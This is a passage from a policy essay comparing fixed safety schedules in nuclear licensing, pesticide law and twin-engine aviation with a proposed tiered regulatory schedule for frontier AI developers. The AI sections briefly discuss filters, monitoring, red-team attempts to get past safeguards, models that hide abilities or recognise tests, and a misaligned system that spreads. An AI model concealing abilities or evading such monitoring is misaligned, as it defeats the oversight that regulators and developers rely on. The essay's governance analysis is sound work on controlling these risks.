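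A bounding analysis treats the worst credible accident as though it would happen, so it doesn't show which improvements would reduce risk the most. It also still requires a judgement about probability, because the developer has to decide which accidents are credible. If the developer leaves out an accident because it seems too far-fetched, the calculation no longer gives an upper limit.

Bounding analysis works best where physics limits the harm. The amount of radioactive material in a reactor sets a maximum for how much can escape. An AI developer has no comparable figure, because the compute used to train a model doesn't limit how much damage people could do with it. The developer could still use a bounding analysis for a narrow question, such as how much data a thief could copy through a connection with a fixed maximum speed.

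### What the new reactor rule kept

AERI was in one half of the staff's draft of Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors. In 2024 the commissioners told staff to remove that half. The NRC approved the final rule on 25 March 2026. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the rule is voluntary, so developers can still apply under the older rules.

The final version still doesn't require PRA. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) reports that an applicant must explicitly consider risk but may use a PRA, another systematic method or a combination. The NRC also expanded the wording on alternative approaches after the public comments, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. A bounding analysis could presumably qualify, though the applicant would probably have to persuade the NRC that it was systematic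 enough. This is more flexible than a dose limit written into the rule, but applicants will find it harder to know beforehand whether the NRC will accept their analysis.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* makes a similar complaint about the risk measures that applicants must choose. The institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, expects most applicants to use established benchmarks to avoid trouble with the regulator. The benchmarks would then become a fixed standard that was never made explicit.

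The institute also criticises Part 53 for keeping a fixed limit on how much a plant may rely on any single safety feature. It would rather set the limit according to the risk analysis and its uncertainty. But an analysis can miss a way for a safety feature to fail, as early designers did when they ran the cables for separate safety systems through the same rooms at Browns Ferry. The fixed limit is most valuable when the risk estimate is wrong. Nuclear regulation, like the other fields that Touzet and colleagues examined, combines fixed rules with risk analysis.

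## Pesticides: a tenfold margin unless reliable data support another

American pesticide law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to add a tenfold safety margin for infants and children when it decides how much of a pesticide may remain on food. The EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that margin would be safe.

### From a dose in rats to a limit on food

Toxicologists can't ethically feed people pesticides to find a harmful dose, so they give different doses to groups of animals and find the highest dose that causes no observed harm. Regulators usually divide that dose by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added a third factor of ten, for children.

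Suppose rats show no harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day.

1. Dividing by 10 for the difference between rats and people gives 1 milligram.
2. Dividing by 10 for differences among people gives 0.1 milligrams.
3. Dividing by 10 for infants and children gives 0.01 milligrams.

A 12-kilogram toddler could then safely take in 0.12 milligrams a day, instead of 1.2 milligrams without the last step. If fruit contained half a milligram of the pesticide per kilogram, the toddler would reach the limit after eating 240 grams of fruit instead of 2.4 kilograms. This difference could determine whether growers can use the pesticide.

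These factors don't replace testing, because they divide a dose that tests must first establish. They also can't fully make up for a poor test. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a study of ten animals has about a 35% chance of finding no harm. A small study can therefore lead to a laxer limit than a large one, much as poor elicitation can make an AI model look safer than it is.

*Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) by Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), recommends a method that avoids this. The analyst picks a small amount of harm, calculates the range of doses that could plausibly cause it, and starts from the bottom of that range. A study with few animals gives a wider range and therefore a lower starting dose, so a company gains by testing properly.

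### What the Act says

The Act replaced a much more rigid rule, the Delaney Clause of 1958, which barred cancer-causing additives from processed food, however small the risk. In 1988 the EPA tried to relax the clause for several pesticides that posed a negligible risk of cancer, but an environmental group sued, and the court held that only Congress could change it. *Two Decades of Enhancing Children’s Environmental Health Protection* describes the 1996 Act as a compromise between public concern for children and industry's complaints about the clause's inflexibility.

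Under the Food Quality Protection Act, the EPA must apply "an additional tenfold margin of safety" to account for harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data. It may use a different margin for infants and children "only if, on the basis of reliable data, such margin will be safe" for them (quoted in Naidenko, 2020, *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children’s health safety factor*).

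Bank supervisors also require larger margins where data are weak, but they leave the bank to work out how large. For pesticides, Congress chose the number, and anyone who wants a smaller one needs evidence. In 2002 the EPA acknowledged "a presumption in favor of applying" the tenfold factor and said it would consider a larger one where necessary. But the Act doesn't define "reliable data", so the EPA decides when the evidence is good enough.

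The margin serves a broader requirement that the EPA ensure "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" to children from their total exposure to a pesticide, as an EPA rule in the Federal Register (2025) restates it.

### Checking the hundred against data

Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) call the choice arbitrary in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*. The factor was originally meant to cover the combined effects of chemicals in food, as well as differences between animals and people and among people. By the early 1980s experts had dropped combined effects from the explanation and described the same number as ten for differences between animals and people times ten for differences among people.

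Researchers later compared the factor with measurements on many chemicals. Martin and colleagues collected their results, some of which show how often a factor of ten is large enough:

| Comparison | Data | Share that a factor of ten covers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and sensitive rats | 490 tests of lethal doses | 92% |
| Adult and newborn animals | 238 chemicals, lethal doses | 86% |
| Mice and people | 61 cancer drugs | 63% |
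| Rats and people | 61 cancer drugs | 81% |
| Monkeys and people | 61 cancer drugs | 95% |
| Dogs and people | 61 cancer drugs | 97% |

Body size explains much of the difference between mice and dogs. Small animals use energy faster for their weight and usually tolerate more of a chemical per kilogram. For a mouse, adjusting for size alone requires a factor of about seven, which leaves little of the factor of ten for other differences.

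These data are a rough guide at best. Lethal doses are a poor measure of subtle harm, and doctors usually inject cancer drugs into sick patients, whereas people swallow pesticide residues in small amounts for years.

The table shows that neither factor of ten is a worst case. This weakens some toxicologists' argument that multiplying the two is too cautious because a chemical is unlikely to be unusual in both ways at once. Martin and colleagues calculate that the full factor of 100 is too small for 15 to 20% of chemicals tested in rats. Other estimates range from under 5% to nearly 40%, depending largely on how the analyst assumes sensitivity varies.

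Whether that is good enough depends on how much risk people will accept, and no law defines that in numbers. One proposal would allow a minor harmful effect in fewer than 1 person in 100,000. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16 in 100,000 healthy adults differ from the typical person by more than a factor of ten, and that estimate doesn't include children or sick people.

Checking a default against data can also support keeping it. When a pesticide has only a 90-day animal study, European assessors divide the highest harmless dose by an extra 2 to allow for lifelong exposure. Bennekou and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,200 rat studies on 436 pesticide ingredients, which found that this dose was similar whether the study lasted two weeks or two years. Earlier work had found a larger difference between short and long studies, partly because as rats grow, they eat less relative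 to their weight and so get a smaller dose from the same feed. Bennekou and colleagues kept the 2 as a reasonably protective figure.

A regulator with little data needs a larger default to get the same protection. EFSA's *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that uncertainty about how much chemicals vary adds to the variation itself. To use invented figures, if a factor of 10 would cover 95% of chemicals when the variation is well known, a regulator who had studied only a handful might need 15 or 20 to be as confident of covering 95%. The first regulator to write a schedule for frontier AI would also have little data.

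Changing a default is much harder than checking it. When the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split the two tenfold factors into smaller ones in 1993, he chose values that still multiplied to 100, partly to avoid what he called a "cataclysmic re-evaluation" of every chemical. In October 2026, Bennekou and colleagues recommended that an international group review the basis of the 100-fold factor. They kept it in the meantime because regulators worldwide use it and changing it would need international agreement.

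### Replacing one part of a default

Dividing the factor into parts had a practical purpose. Under the version that EFSA uses, evidence about one part can replace that part while the others stay in place:

| Source of difference | How the body absorbs and removes the chemical | How strongly the body reacts to it |
|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4 | 2.5 |
| Among people | 3.16 | 3.16 |

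The four numbers multiply to about 100. Suppose a company's study shows that people clear its pesticide from their bodies only 1.5 times more slowly than rats. The assessor replaces the 4 with 1.5, and the total falls to about 37. The harmless dose of 10 milligrams then gives a limit of 0.27 milligrams instead of 0.1. If the study had found a factor of 8, the total would be 200 and the limit 0.05.

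Toxicologists call these replacements chemical-specific adjustment factors. They give a company credit for partial knowledge, whereas a trading desk keeps or loses its whole model. But a company that expects a study to support a factor of 8 is better off skipping the study and keeping the default of 4. Martin and colleagues want defaults set closer to a reasonable worst case, so that more companies would gain from producing data.

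A regulator must also decide what evidence is enough to replace a default. In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the US National Research Council advised the EPA to identify its defaults, explain the reasons for them, and set out the criteria for departing from them. Criteria written beforehand make it harder for an agency to lower its standard of proof for a study whose result it likes, or raise it for one it dislikes. The council's committee couldn't agree on how demanding the criteria should be, and the report included opposing papers by committee members.

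EFSA asks for less. Bennekou and colleagues let an assessor depart from any default by giving reasons, and say that robust data on the particular chemical should always take priority. Without such data, the default stays. *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, an EFSA study of birth defects, considered whether any available information cast doubt on the default of ten times ten, found none, and used the default.

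### How often the EPA kept the children's margin

The EPA has applied the extra tenfold margin much less often than a presumption in its favour would suggest. Naidenko, who works for the Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, reports her own count and three earlier ones:

| Count | Cases | Kept at tenfold | Some other margin | No extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers Union, 2001 | 82 decisions on organophosphate insecticides | 13 | Not given | Not given |
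| National Research Council, 2006 | 59 pesticides | 5 | 6 | 48 |
| Congress's auditors, 2013 | Decisions from 1996 to 2012 | 22% | Not given | Not given |
| Naidenko, long-term exposure through food | 41 other pesticides | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| Naidenko, organophosphates since 2015 | 12 pesticides | 11 | 0 | 1 |

Organophosphates are insecticides that attack the nervous system. Naidenko's figures include some draft assessments, so the EPA may have changed a few of them later.

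Naidenko considers the low numbers a missed opportunity to protect children. The numbers alone don't show that the EPA broke the law, because the Act lets it drop the margin when it has reliable data. Congress intended the EPA to remove the margin when a company has tested its pesticide thoroughly on young animals and found them no more sensitive than adults.

The EPA's reasons for keeping a margin partly fit this reading. Outside the organophosphates, the usual reason was a gap in the data, such as a missing study or one in which even the lowest dose caused harm. For people who repeatedly inhale the fungicide chlorothalonil, the EPA applied a thirtyfold margin. It used a factor of 3 because the study found no harmless dose and a factor of 10 because the study covered only brief exposure.

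Other decisions are harder to defend. In 1998 EPA scientists recommended the full tenfold margin for short-term exposure to the fungicide tebuconazole, which had harmed the developing nervous systems of animals. Ten years later the agency reduced the margin to threefold, citing an unpublished analysis. Outsiders can see the change but can't check whether the data justified it.

### Chlorpyrifos and the meaning of "reliable"

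Of the 12 organophosphates in Naidenko's count, only chlorpyrifos, the most heavily used, lacked the margin. American farmers applied roughly 5 to 8 million pounds of it in 2016. It blocks an enzyme that nerves need, and regulators had long based its limits on the dose that affects this enzyme. Studies of exposed children suggested that it might also harm the developing brain.

Two environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 2007 to end the use of chlorpyrifos on food. In 2015 the agency decided to keep the tenfold margin for organophosphates because it didn't know what dose would affect a child's brain development, and it applied the margin in its 2016 assessment of the pesticide. In 2017, under a new administration, the EPA rejected the petition and supported having no extra margin.

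It relied on a study by Dow AgroSciences, which made chlorpyrifos. In female rats dosed repeatedly, 0.80 milligrams per kilogram a day reduced the enzyme's activity by 10% in pups, while adults needed 1.0 for the same reduction. The pups were only about 1.25 times as sensitive as the adults, which is good evidence against a tenfold difference in the effect on the enzyme. But the EPA had kept the margin because of possible effects on the brain, which this comparison did not measure. Naidenko also objects that the study was unpublished and that no independent scientists had reviewed it.

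In 2019 the EPA rejected the groups' objections, arguing that their data weren't reliable enough to show that the limits on chlorpyrifos were unsafe. This reversed the burden of proof, since the Act requires reliable data to drop the margin, not to keep it. In April 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could keep the limits only if it found them safe, and ordered it either to revise them and find the revised limits safe or to revoke them.

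The EPA restored the tenfold margin that August and revoked all the limits, which ended the use of chlorpyrifos on food crops. Growers sued, and in November 2023 another appeals court overturned the ban because the EPA had not properly considered a narrower one. The agency's staff had identified 11 crops, including apples and soybeans, on which farmers in some states might be able to use chlorpyrifos safely even with the tenfold margin. In December 2024 the EPA proposed allowing it on those 11 and ending its use on all other food crops. By then the petition was 17 years old, and federal law had allowed chlorpyrifos on food crops for all but about two of those years.

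## A fixed schedule for AI developers, worked through

An AI rule that worked like the EPA's tenfold margin would need a trigger, a list of required safeguards and a standard of evidence for departing from that list. To test such a rule, suppose the company in the example, which still has no customers or evaluation team, trained its model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and spent $450 million on AI research last year. These figures are invented, as are the thresholds, prices and time limits in the schedule below.

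### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | When the developer knows it | How an outsider checks it | What it misses | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Cloud bills and training records | Better methods; extra computing when the model runs | Covered at once |
| Research spending | When it sets its budget | Audited accounts | Dangerous models from cheaper developers | Not covered below $1 billion |
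| Size of deployment | After release | Customer and usage records | Stolen weights; internal use | Not covered until it has customers |
| Tests run by others | After training | Repeating the tests | Abilities the testers fail to elicit | Unknown until a tester is free |

Compute is the only one of the four that covers this company before its release. But it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many leading models at coding and was probably trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models also do better with more computing time per question, which training compute doesn't count. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model.

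Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It would apply to everything the developer does, including how it guards research secrets and whether it vets staff who could sabotage its systems. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the group of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do.

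The sample rule would miss the company in the example, which spent less than half the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer for that case. They also mention a hybrid that covers any developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. A schedule could therefore apply to any developer that exceeds either the spending threshold or the compute threshold.

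The drafter must also define training compute. Suppose a developer's final training run took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, an earlier failed run took 1.5 × 10^25, and another model used 10^25 to generate training data. The final run alone is below 10^26, but the total is 1.05 × 10^26. Counting all of the project's compute is slightly too strict, but it leaves less to argue about, and an inspector can check the total against the developer's computing bills.

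### How a compute threshold drifts

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later (10^26 ÷ 3²). If they become six times as efficient each year, it takes about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirty-sixth of the original compute. Someone could then train an equally capable model and stay far below the original threshold.

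Companies are also buying more computing power, so a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. A regulator worried about one particular danger, such as help with making a virus, has to lower the threshold every year, while one who wants to watch only the leading companies has to raise it. This schedule uses falling compute thresholds to address particular dangers and research spending to identify the leading companies.

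The reduction could be automatic, with the regulator dividing the thresholds by three every January unless published evidence supported another figure. Dividing by six would be more cautious, but the thresholds would soon cover very small projects. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million and computing prices stay the same, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP now corresponds to a $10 million training run. After two years, sixfold cuts would lower that to about $280,000, and threefold cuts to about $1.1 million. The slower rate seems more workable, but some dangerous models will fall below the thresholds if algorithms improve faster than that.

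### The schedule

| Safeguard | Line 1: from 10^25 FLOP | Line 2: from 10^26 FLOP | Line 3: from 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Encrypt the weights and register every copy | Also have two people approve each access, check staff backgrounds and cap outgoing data | Also train with no internet connection |
| Limits on release | None, after notifying the regulator | 10,000 identified customers at first; ten times as many after each 90 days without a serious failure | 100 organisations approved by the regulator |
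| Filters and monitoring | Use an approved filter against requests for help with weapons | Also screen answers, keep logs and pay outsiders to find ways around the filters | Also monitor staff's use and review serious alerts within 30 minutes |
| Outside testing | A short standard test | Give two approved testers full access for 30 business days before release | The same, and again at intervals during training |
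| Open weights | Allowed after 90 days of access through the company's own servers | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A model's compute determines its line. A company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research must meet at least line 2 for all its general-purpose models. If an outside tester finds a clearly dangerous ability, the model moves up a line. This last rule adds an evaluation-based requirement to the fixed schedule, but the schedule still applies if a developer skips the test.

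The company in the example is on line 2. It can't start selling next month, because outside testing alone takes six weeks and it has to hire security engineers first. It might open in its fourth month with 10,000 customers. At $200 a month each, they would bring in $2 million a month, which is little for a company whose training run cost about $300 million. After nine months without a serious failure, it could have up to ten million customers. The early limit on customers would probably cost the company more than all the security work, but the company would know the terms before it began.

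These safeguards differ in how much they depend on the model's capability.

Weight security works on any model, but the regulator still has to guess who will try to steal the weights. Line 2 should keep out a professional criminal group, but it would be too weak to stop a foreign government.

Limits on release also work without a capability test. If one customer in a million would try to use the model for an attack, a service with 100 million customers would have about 100 attackers, while one with 10,000 would have a 1% chance of having any. But attackers may try harder than others to get an account, so the company also has to check who its customers are.

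How well a filter works depends partly on how capable the model is. The regulator can check a filter against a list of known dangers and approve it, and many developers can then use it, including those with no virologists. But nobody can filter for a danger they haven't thought of. A very capable model may also understand a disguised request that a filter built on a weaker model misses.

Outside testing produces the evidence the company needs to leave the schedule and may show that line 2 is too lax, but it doesn't make the model safer by itself.

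A developer can follow the rule on open weights without knowing what its model can do, and the case for the rule is strongest when nobody knows. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of harm a year. If the company notices after three months and withdraws it, the harm is $500 million. If the weights are public, the harm might continue for five years until defences catch up, for a total of $10 billion. With a 5% chance of danger, the expected harm is $25 million in the first case and $500 million in the second. Publication would have to be worth at least $475 million more than access through the company's servers. It might be, since open weights let outside researchers study a model closely and let small firms run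 it themselves. If the model is harmless, which is 95% likely here, the ban loses those benefits without preventing any harm.

### Mehta's formula

Line 2 treats a model that answers customers' questions the same as one that edits the company's own software. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system based on bank rules that would distinguish between them. That system covers only models that developers use internally, and the schedule above places few requirements on those models before line 3.

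Mehta's first measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how far the damage could spread if a model acted against its developer's wishes:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective training compute. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

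The second, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, adds up the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

An hour of testing counts for less if the tester works for the developer or can't see inside the model. Mehta's illustrative access weights are 1.0 for full access, 0.7 for permission to retrain the model, 0.4 for use through an interface with raised limits, and 0.2 for ordinary "black-box" use. A black-box team would therefore need 5,000 hours to get the same credit as an equally independent team with 1,000 hours of full access. Giving more credit for deeper access seems about right, but even 5,000 hours of questions may not reveal what a tester with full access could find by retraining the model.

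The third measure, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), runs from 0 to 1 and has no explicit formula. It combines results from a standard set of tests of how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows policies and limits its use of tools under pressure.

The model in Mehta's worked example is a research agent, also trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, so its ECAR is 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can use, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The rule uses those upper figures, which give an ECAR of 6.4 × 10^25 and put the model in the top tier, above 5 × 10^25. Testers worked 1,680 hours, but these count as only 588 against a minimum of 1,000, and the model's robustness score is 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75. The developer would have to isolate the agent's network, stop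 the agent from changing production software until an independent audit, and give the agent no more users or tools. Mehta labels all these thresholds as illustrative.

The company in the example has a CRTH of zero and no ARS, but it could still calculate its ECAR if a regulator supplied standard tables for autonomy and reach. Mehta proposes using such tables to set a floor under developers' own figures, much like the output floor for banks, and would require developers to publish both results. Suppose the company claims an autonomy of 0.4 and a reach of 0.1, for an ECAR of 1.2 × 10^25, while the tables give 0.8 and 0.25, for an ECAR of 6 × 10^25. The published results would show a fivefold gap. If the regulator used the full standard result as the floor, the model would be in the top tier. If it set the floor at 72.5% of the standard result, as for banks, the floor would be 4.35 × 10^25,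 just below that tier.

Measuring autonomy and reach against the current leaders makes a rule against one fixed danger laxer as the leaders advance. If the most autonomous system becomes twice as autonomous on the regulator's scale, every other model's score halves, although those models can do as much harm as before. Mehta considers this adjustment appropriate for monitoring the industry as a whole, and would separately tighten controls when capabilities rise quickly.

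Mehta also lists where the analogy with banks fails. Nobody can audit capability as they would a balance sheet, and no market constantly reprices a developer's risk. AI can change within weeks, leaving supervisors little time for judgement. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but nothing comparable exists for a misaligned system that has spread. The measures could therefore give false assurance by making guesses look rigorous. Mehta proposes treating them as provisional and testing them in pilot exercises. The paper reports no experiments, so for now the formula is best seen as a way to organise disclosure.

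### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

Mehta's system is untested, but aviation regulators have spent decades relaxing a fixed limit as evidence came in. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airliners with two engines to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. An airline didn't have to estimate how often its engines failed. Better engines made the limit look too strict, and FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) recounts how the agency let airlines go further in steps:

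| Maximum diversion | First allowed | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Default | No set limit | None required |
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | No set limit | No minimum |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 | 12 months with the aircraft |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes | 2000, in the North Pacific | No new limit | Approval for 180 minutes |

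For approvals beyond 180 minutes, FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the current technical standard, sets a limit of 0.01.

The FAA could triple the distance because a lower engine failure rate almost offsets the risk of a longer diversion. If one engine has stopped and the other fails at a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours, the chance that the second engine will fail during a 60-minute diversion is 1 in 20,000. At a rate of 0.02, the chance during a 180-minute diversion is about 1 in 17,000. This assumes that the failures are independent, which they may not be if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines, so the FAA also requires special procedures for maintenance on both.

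Manufacturers normally need 250,000 engine-hours of service from the world's fleet, which is enough to check the shutdown rate. Over that time, a fleet would have 12 or 13 shutdowns on average at a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours, and five at a rate of 0.02. A fleet with the higher rate would have five or fewer only about 1.5% of the time. Single shutdowns are common enough to count, so nobody has to wait for an aircraft to lose both engines.

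A new aircraft has no service record, so for the Boeing 777 the FAA introduced a second route, in which the manufacturer shows that the new aircraft doesn't have the flaws of its earlier ones and carries out demanding tests on the ground and in flight. A third route combines most of those tests with 15,000 engine-hours. At a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, there is a 47% chance of no shutdowns in 15,000 hours, so the tests have to provide most of the evidence.

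The FAA also monitors engine shutdowns across the world's fleet and can withdraw approval. In April 2018 it cut the limit from 330 to 140 minutes for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). The FAA acted because Rolls-Royce had warned that, after one engine failed, long operation at high thrust might make the other fail before the aircraft landed, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018).

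American twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 of these longer flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over that time, the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. Even so, FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) keeps the default and still requires airlines to get authorisation for routes beyond 60 minutes.

### Leaving the schedule

An AI regulator could copy the steps, but it first has to decide what counts as evidence. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs each measure of danger with a measure of how well the safeguards work. For a given level of acceptable risk, a more dangerous model needs better safeguards. A company on line 2 could therefore earn lighter requirements by showing that its model is weaker, or its safeguards stronger, than assumed for that line.

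To show that its model is weaker, the company would need two approved testers to compare it with a reference model that the regulator has accepted. The testers would have full access to the company's model, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and spend at least 1,000 hours by Mehta's weighting. They would also look for signs that the model recognised the tests. If the model did no better than the reference on any listed danger, it could move to line 1. If the testers could not rule out a danger, it would stay on line 2. An inconclusive result would count as having no estimate.

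Testers can measure safeguards more directly. If they make 3,000 varied attempts to get past the filters and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts would. But at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the company would also have to show that it detects and blocks people who keep trying. With both kinds of evidence, it could skip one of the 90-day steps for adding customers.

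AI companies also have minor failures that they can count, such as working jailbreaks, unexplained data transfers and alerts that staff reviewed late. These are the nearest equivalent to engine shutdowns, but their link to catastrophe is much less certain. The FAA can calculate how a shutdown rate affects the chance of losing both engines, but nobody has a comparable formula linking jailbreaks to pandemics. A good record on these failures should therefore let a company serve more customers, but never publish the weights. To publish them, the company would have to pass the comparison with the reference model.

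The FAA approves aircraft and airlines separately, and the same split would suit AI. A developer's security staff and monitoring carry over from one model to the next, so it could keep credit for running them well, while each new model would have to pass its own tests. Campos and colleagues note that developers can do much of the preparation before training ends, including modelling the risks and forecasting which safeguards they will need. Only the measurements and a search for unexpected dangers have to wait for the finished model.

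The regulator would decide each application using the testers' reports. If developers had to buy cover for catastrophic harm, an insurer could provide another check. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can monitor customers, charge riskier ones more and refuse cover to those that don't follow safety standards. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but also describes how insurers have underpriced risk to win business and encouraged box-checking. For frontier AI, Trout expects the benefits to require a carefully designed mandate and a specialised insurer covering the few major developers. The insurer's approval should therefore be an extra condition, and the regulator should not treat it as proof of safety.

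Four events would send the company back to its original line:

1. It retrains the model or gives it substantially more tools or computing time, so that the tests no longer describe what it sells.
2. A method of getting past the filters keeps working for more than seven days after the company learns of it, or a copy of the weights is missing.
3. Testers find a fault in the method behind the earlier approval. Every developer that relied on it would go back, as all the 787s with the affected engines did.
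4. Twelve months pass without a new test.

The return would be automatic, as it is for a trading desk that fails its tests, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. Returning is harder for an AI company with ten million customers than for an airline that can choose a different route. Closing most of the customers' accounts overnight could harm people who depend on the service. The company could instead stop accepting new customers, restore the stricter filters at once and switch off the riskiest tools until it passed again.

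### Small developers, evasion and the incentive to test

Small developers would object that fixed requirements suit companies with plenty of money. Line 2 might cost the company in the example $25 million in its first year, or 8% of its $300 million training run. Line 1 might cost $500,000, which is 5% of a $10 million run. But after two years of falling thresholds, line 1 would also apply to a $1.1 million run, and the same safeguards would cost 45% as much as the training. Cloud providers could reduce this cost by selling approved security and filters to many developers at once. If that lowered it to $50,000, the safeguards would cost less than 5% as much as the training. Mehta also suggests grants and free compliance tools. Without such help, the regulator would have to stop lowering the threshold for line 1 or accept that lowering it will drive some small developers out.

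Developers could also train just below a threshold, divide their spending among several companies, or use a large model's answers to train a smaller one. On divided spending, Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few leading developers. Counting all of a project's computing, including what the large model used to write its answers, would partly address the use of those answers for training. But it would leave out the computing used to train the large model, and a developer could use answers from another company's model without knowing how much computing produced them. Training just below a threshold is harder to prevent, though a developer that does so today will probably move to the higher line when the threshold falls in January. Outside tests would have to catch any evasion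 that these measures miss.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules that apply only to dangerous models discourage developers from investigating. A compute trigger avoids this at the start, but a developer already subject to line 2 might still see little point in testing. Suppose an extra test costs $1 million. It has a 20% chance of earning lighter requirements worth $10 million and a 5% chance of revealing a danger that would cost the company $50 million. The expected gain is $2 million and the expected loss is $2.5 million, so after paying for the test, the company would lose an average of $1.5 million by running it.

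For this reason, the outside testing on line 2 is compulsory. The testers report to the regulator, so the company can't avoid bad news by not testing. If the outside testers would have found the danger anyway, the company's extra test has an expected net gain of $1 million, which gives the company a reason to pay for it. If the compulsory test is weak, the company still has some incentive to avoid the extra test, because the outside testers could miss what its own staff might find.

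## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The thresholds in the schedule for AI developers were invented, but a regulator would have to choose real ones. To require two people to approve access to the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, but not those trained with 10^25, it needs some view of how dangerous models of each size are. A fixed schedule therefore still requires an estimate of risk, but the regulator makes it instead of the firm, and for a whole class of models instead of a single one.

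### The estimate inside a schedule

The standard weight for a loan to an unrated company is 100%. The Basel Committee's formula for banks' own ratings gives the same weight to a company with a default probability of about 1.25%, if the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default and the loan runs for two and a half years. In effect, a supervisor who applies the fixed weight treats every unrated company as having about a 1.25% chance of default.

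A regulator's class-wide estimate improves on a firm's own estimate if the firm has a reason to understate its risk. German banks reported lower default probabilities when those figures determined their capital requirements, whereas a regulator does not profit from a low estimate. Companies can still lobby the regulator, as American banks did over their risk weights, but outsiders can follow an argument about one published figure more easily than they can check thousands of private ones. A class-wide estimate can also be more accurate when there is too little data to distinguish between members of the class.

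The arrangement fails when nobody can say how much harm the worst member of the class might cause. Suppose 100 AI models fall on the same line of a schedule. Without safeguards, 99 of them would each cause an expected $1 million of harm a year, and one would cause $10 billion. The average is about $101 million. Safeguards that suit the average are far too expensive for the 99 and far too weak for the other one. The regulator can't work out what to require for the worst model either if it doesn't know whether that model would cause $10 billion or $1 trillion of harm.

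### Five conditions

| Case | Can anyone bound the worst credible outcome? | Are members of a class alike? | Can past losses calibrate the schedule? | Is the trigger hard to game? | Can outcomes check forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | Yes, for the lender: the amount lent | No: one weight covers very different companies | Yes: decades of defaults | Partly: banks can choose riskier borrowers within a class | Yes, over several years |
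| Trading desks | For some positions, such as bonds | No: positions change daily | For ordinary days more than for crises | Mostly: a missing result counts against the desk | Daily, but not for crises |
| Insurers | Often: policies cap what the insurer pays | Partly | For common claims more than for rare disasters | Mostly: supervisors can audit the size of the business | Not for a 1-in-200-year loss |
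| Nuclear plants | Yes: by the radioactive material in the reactor | No: 104 reactors had 80 designs | Hardly: too few serious accidents | Yes: an inspector can measure 20 feet | For components, not for meltdowns |
| Pesticides | Partly: people eat only so much residue | No, but tests show how much chemicals differ | Partly, from animal tests | Yes: the tenfold margin is the default | In animals, rarely in children |
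| Twin-engine aircraft | Yes: the people on board and below | Yes, for one type of engine | Yes: engine shutdowns | Yes: flying time from an airport | Yes, for single shutdowns |
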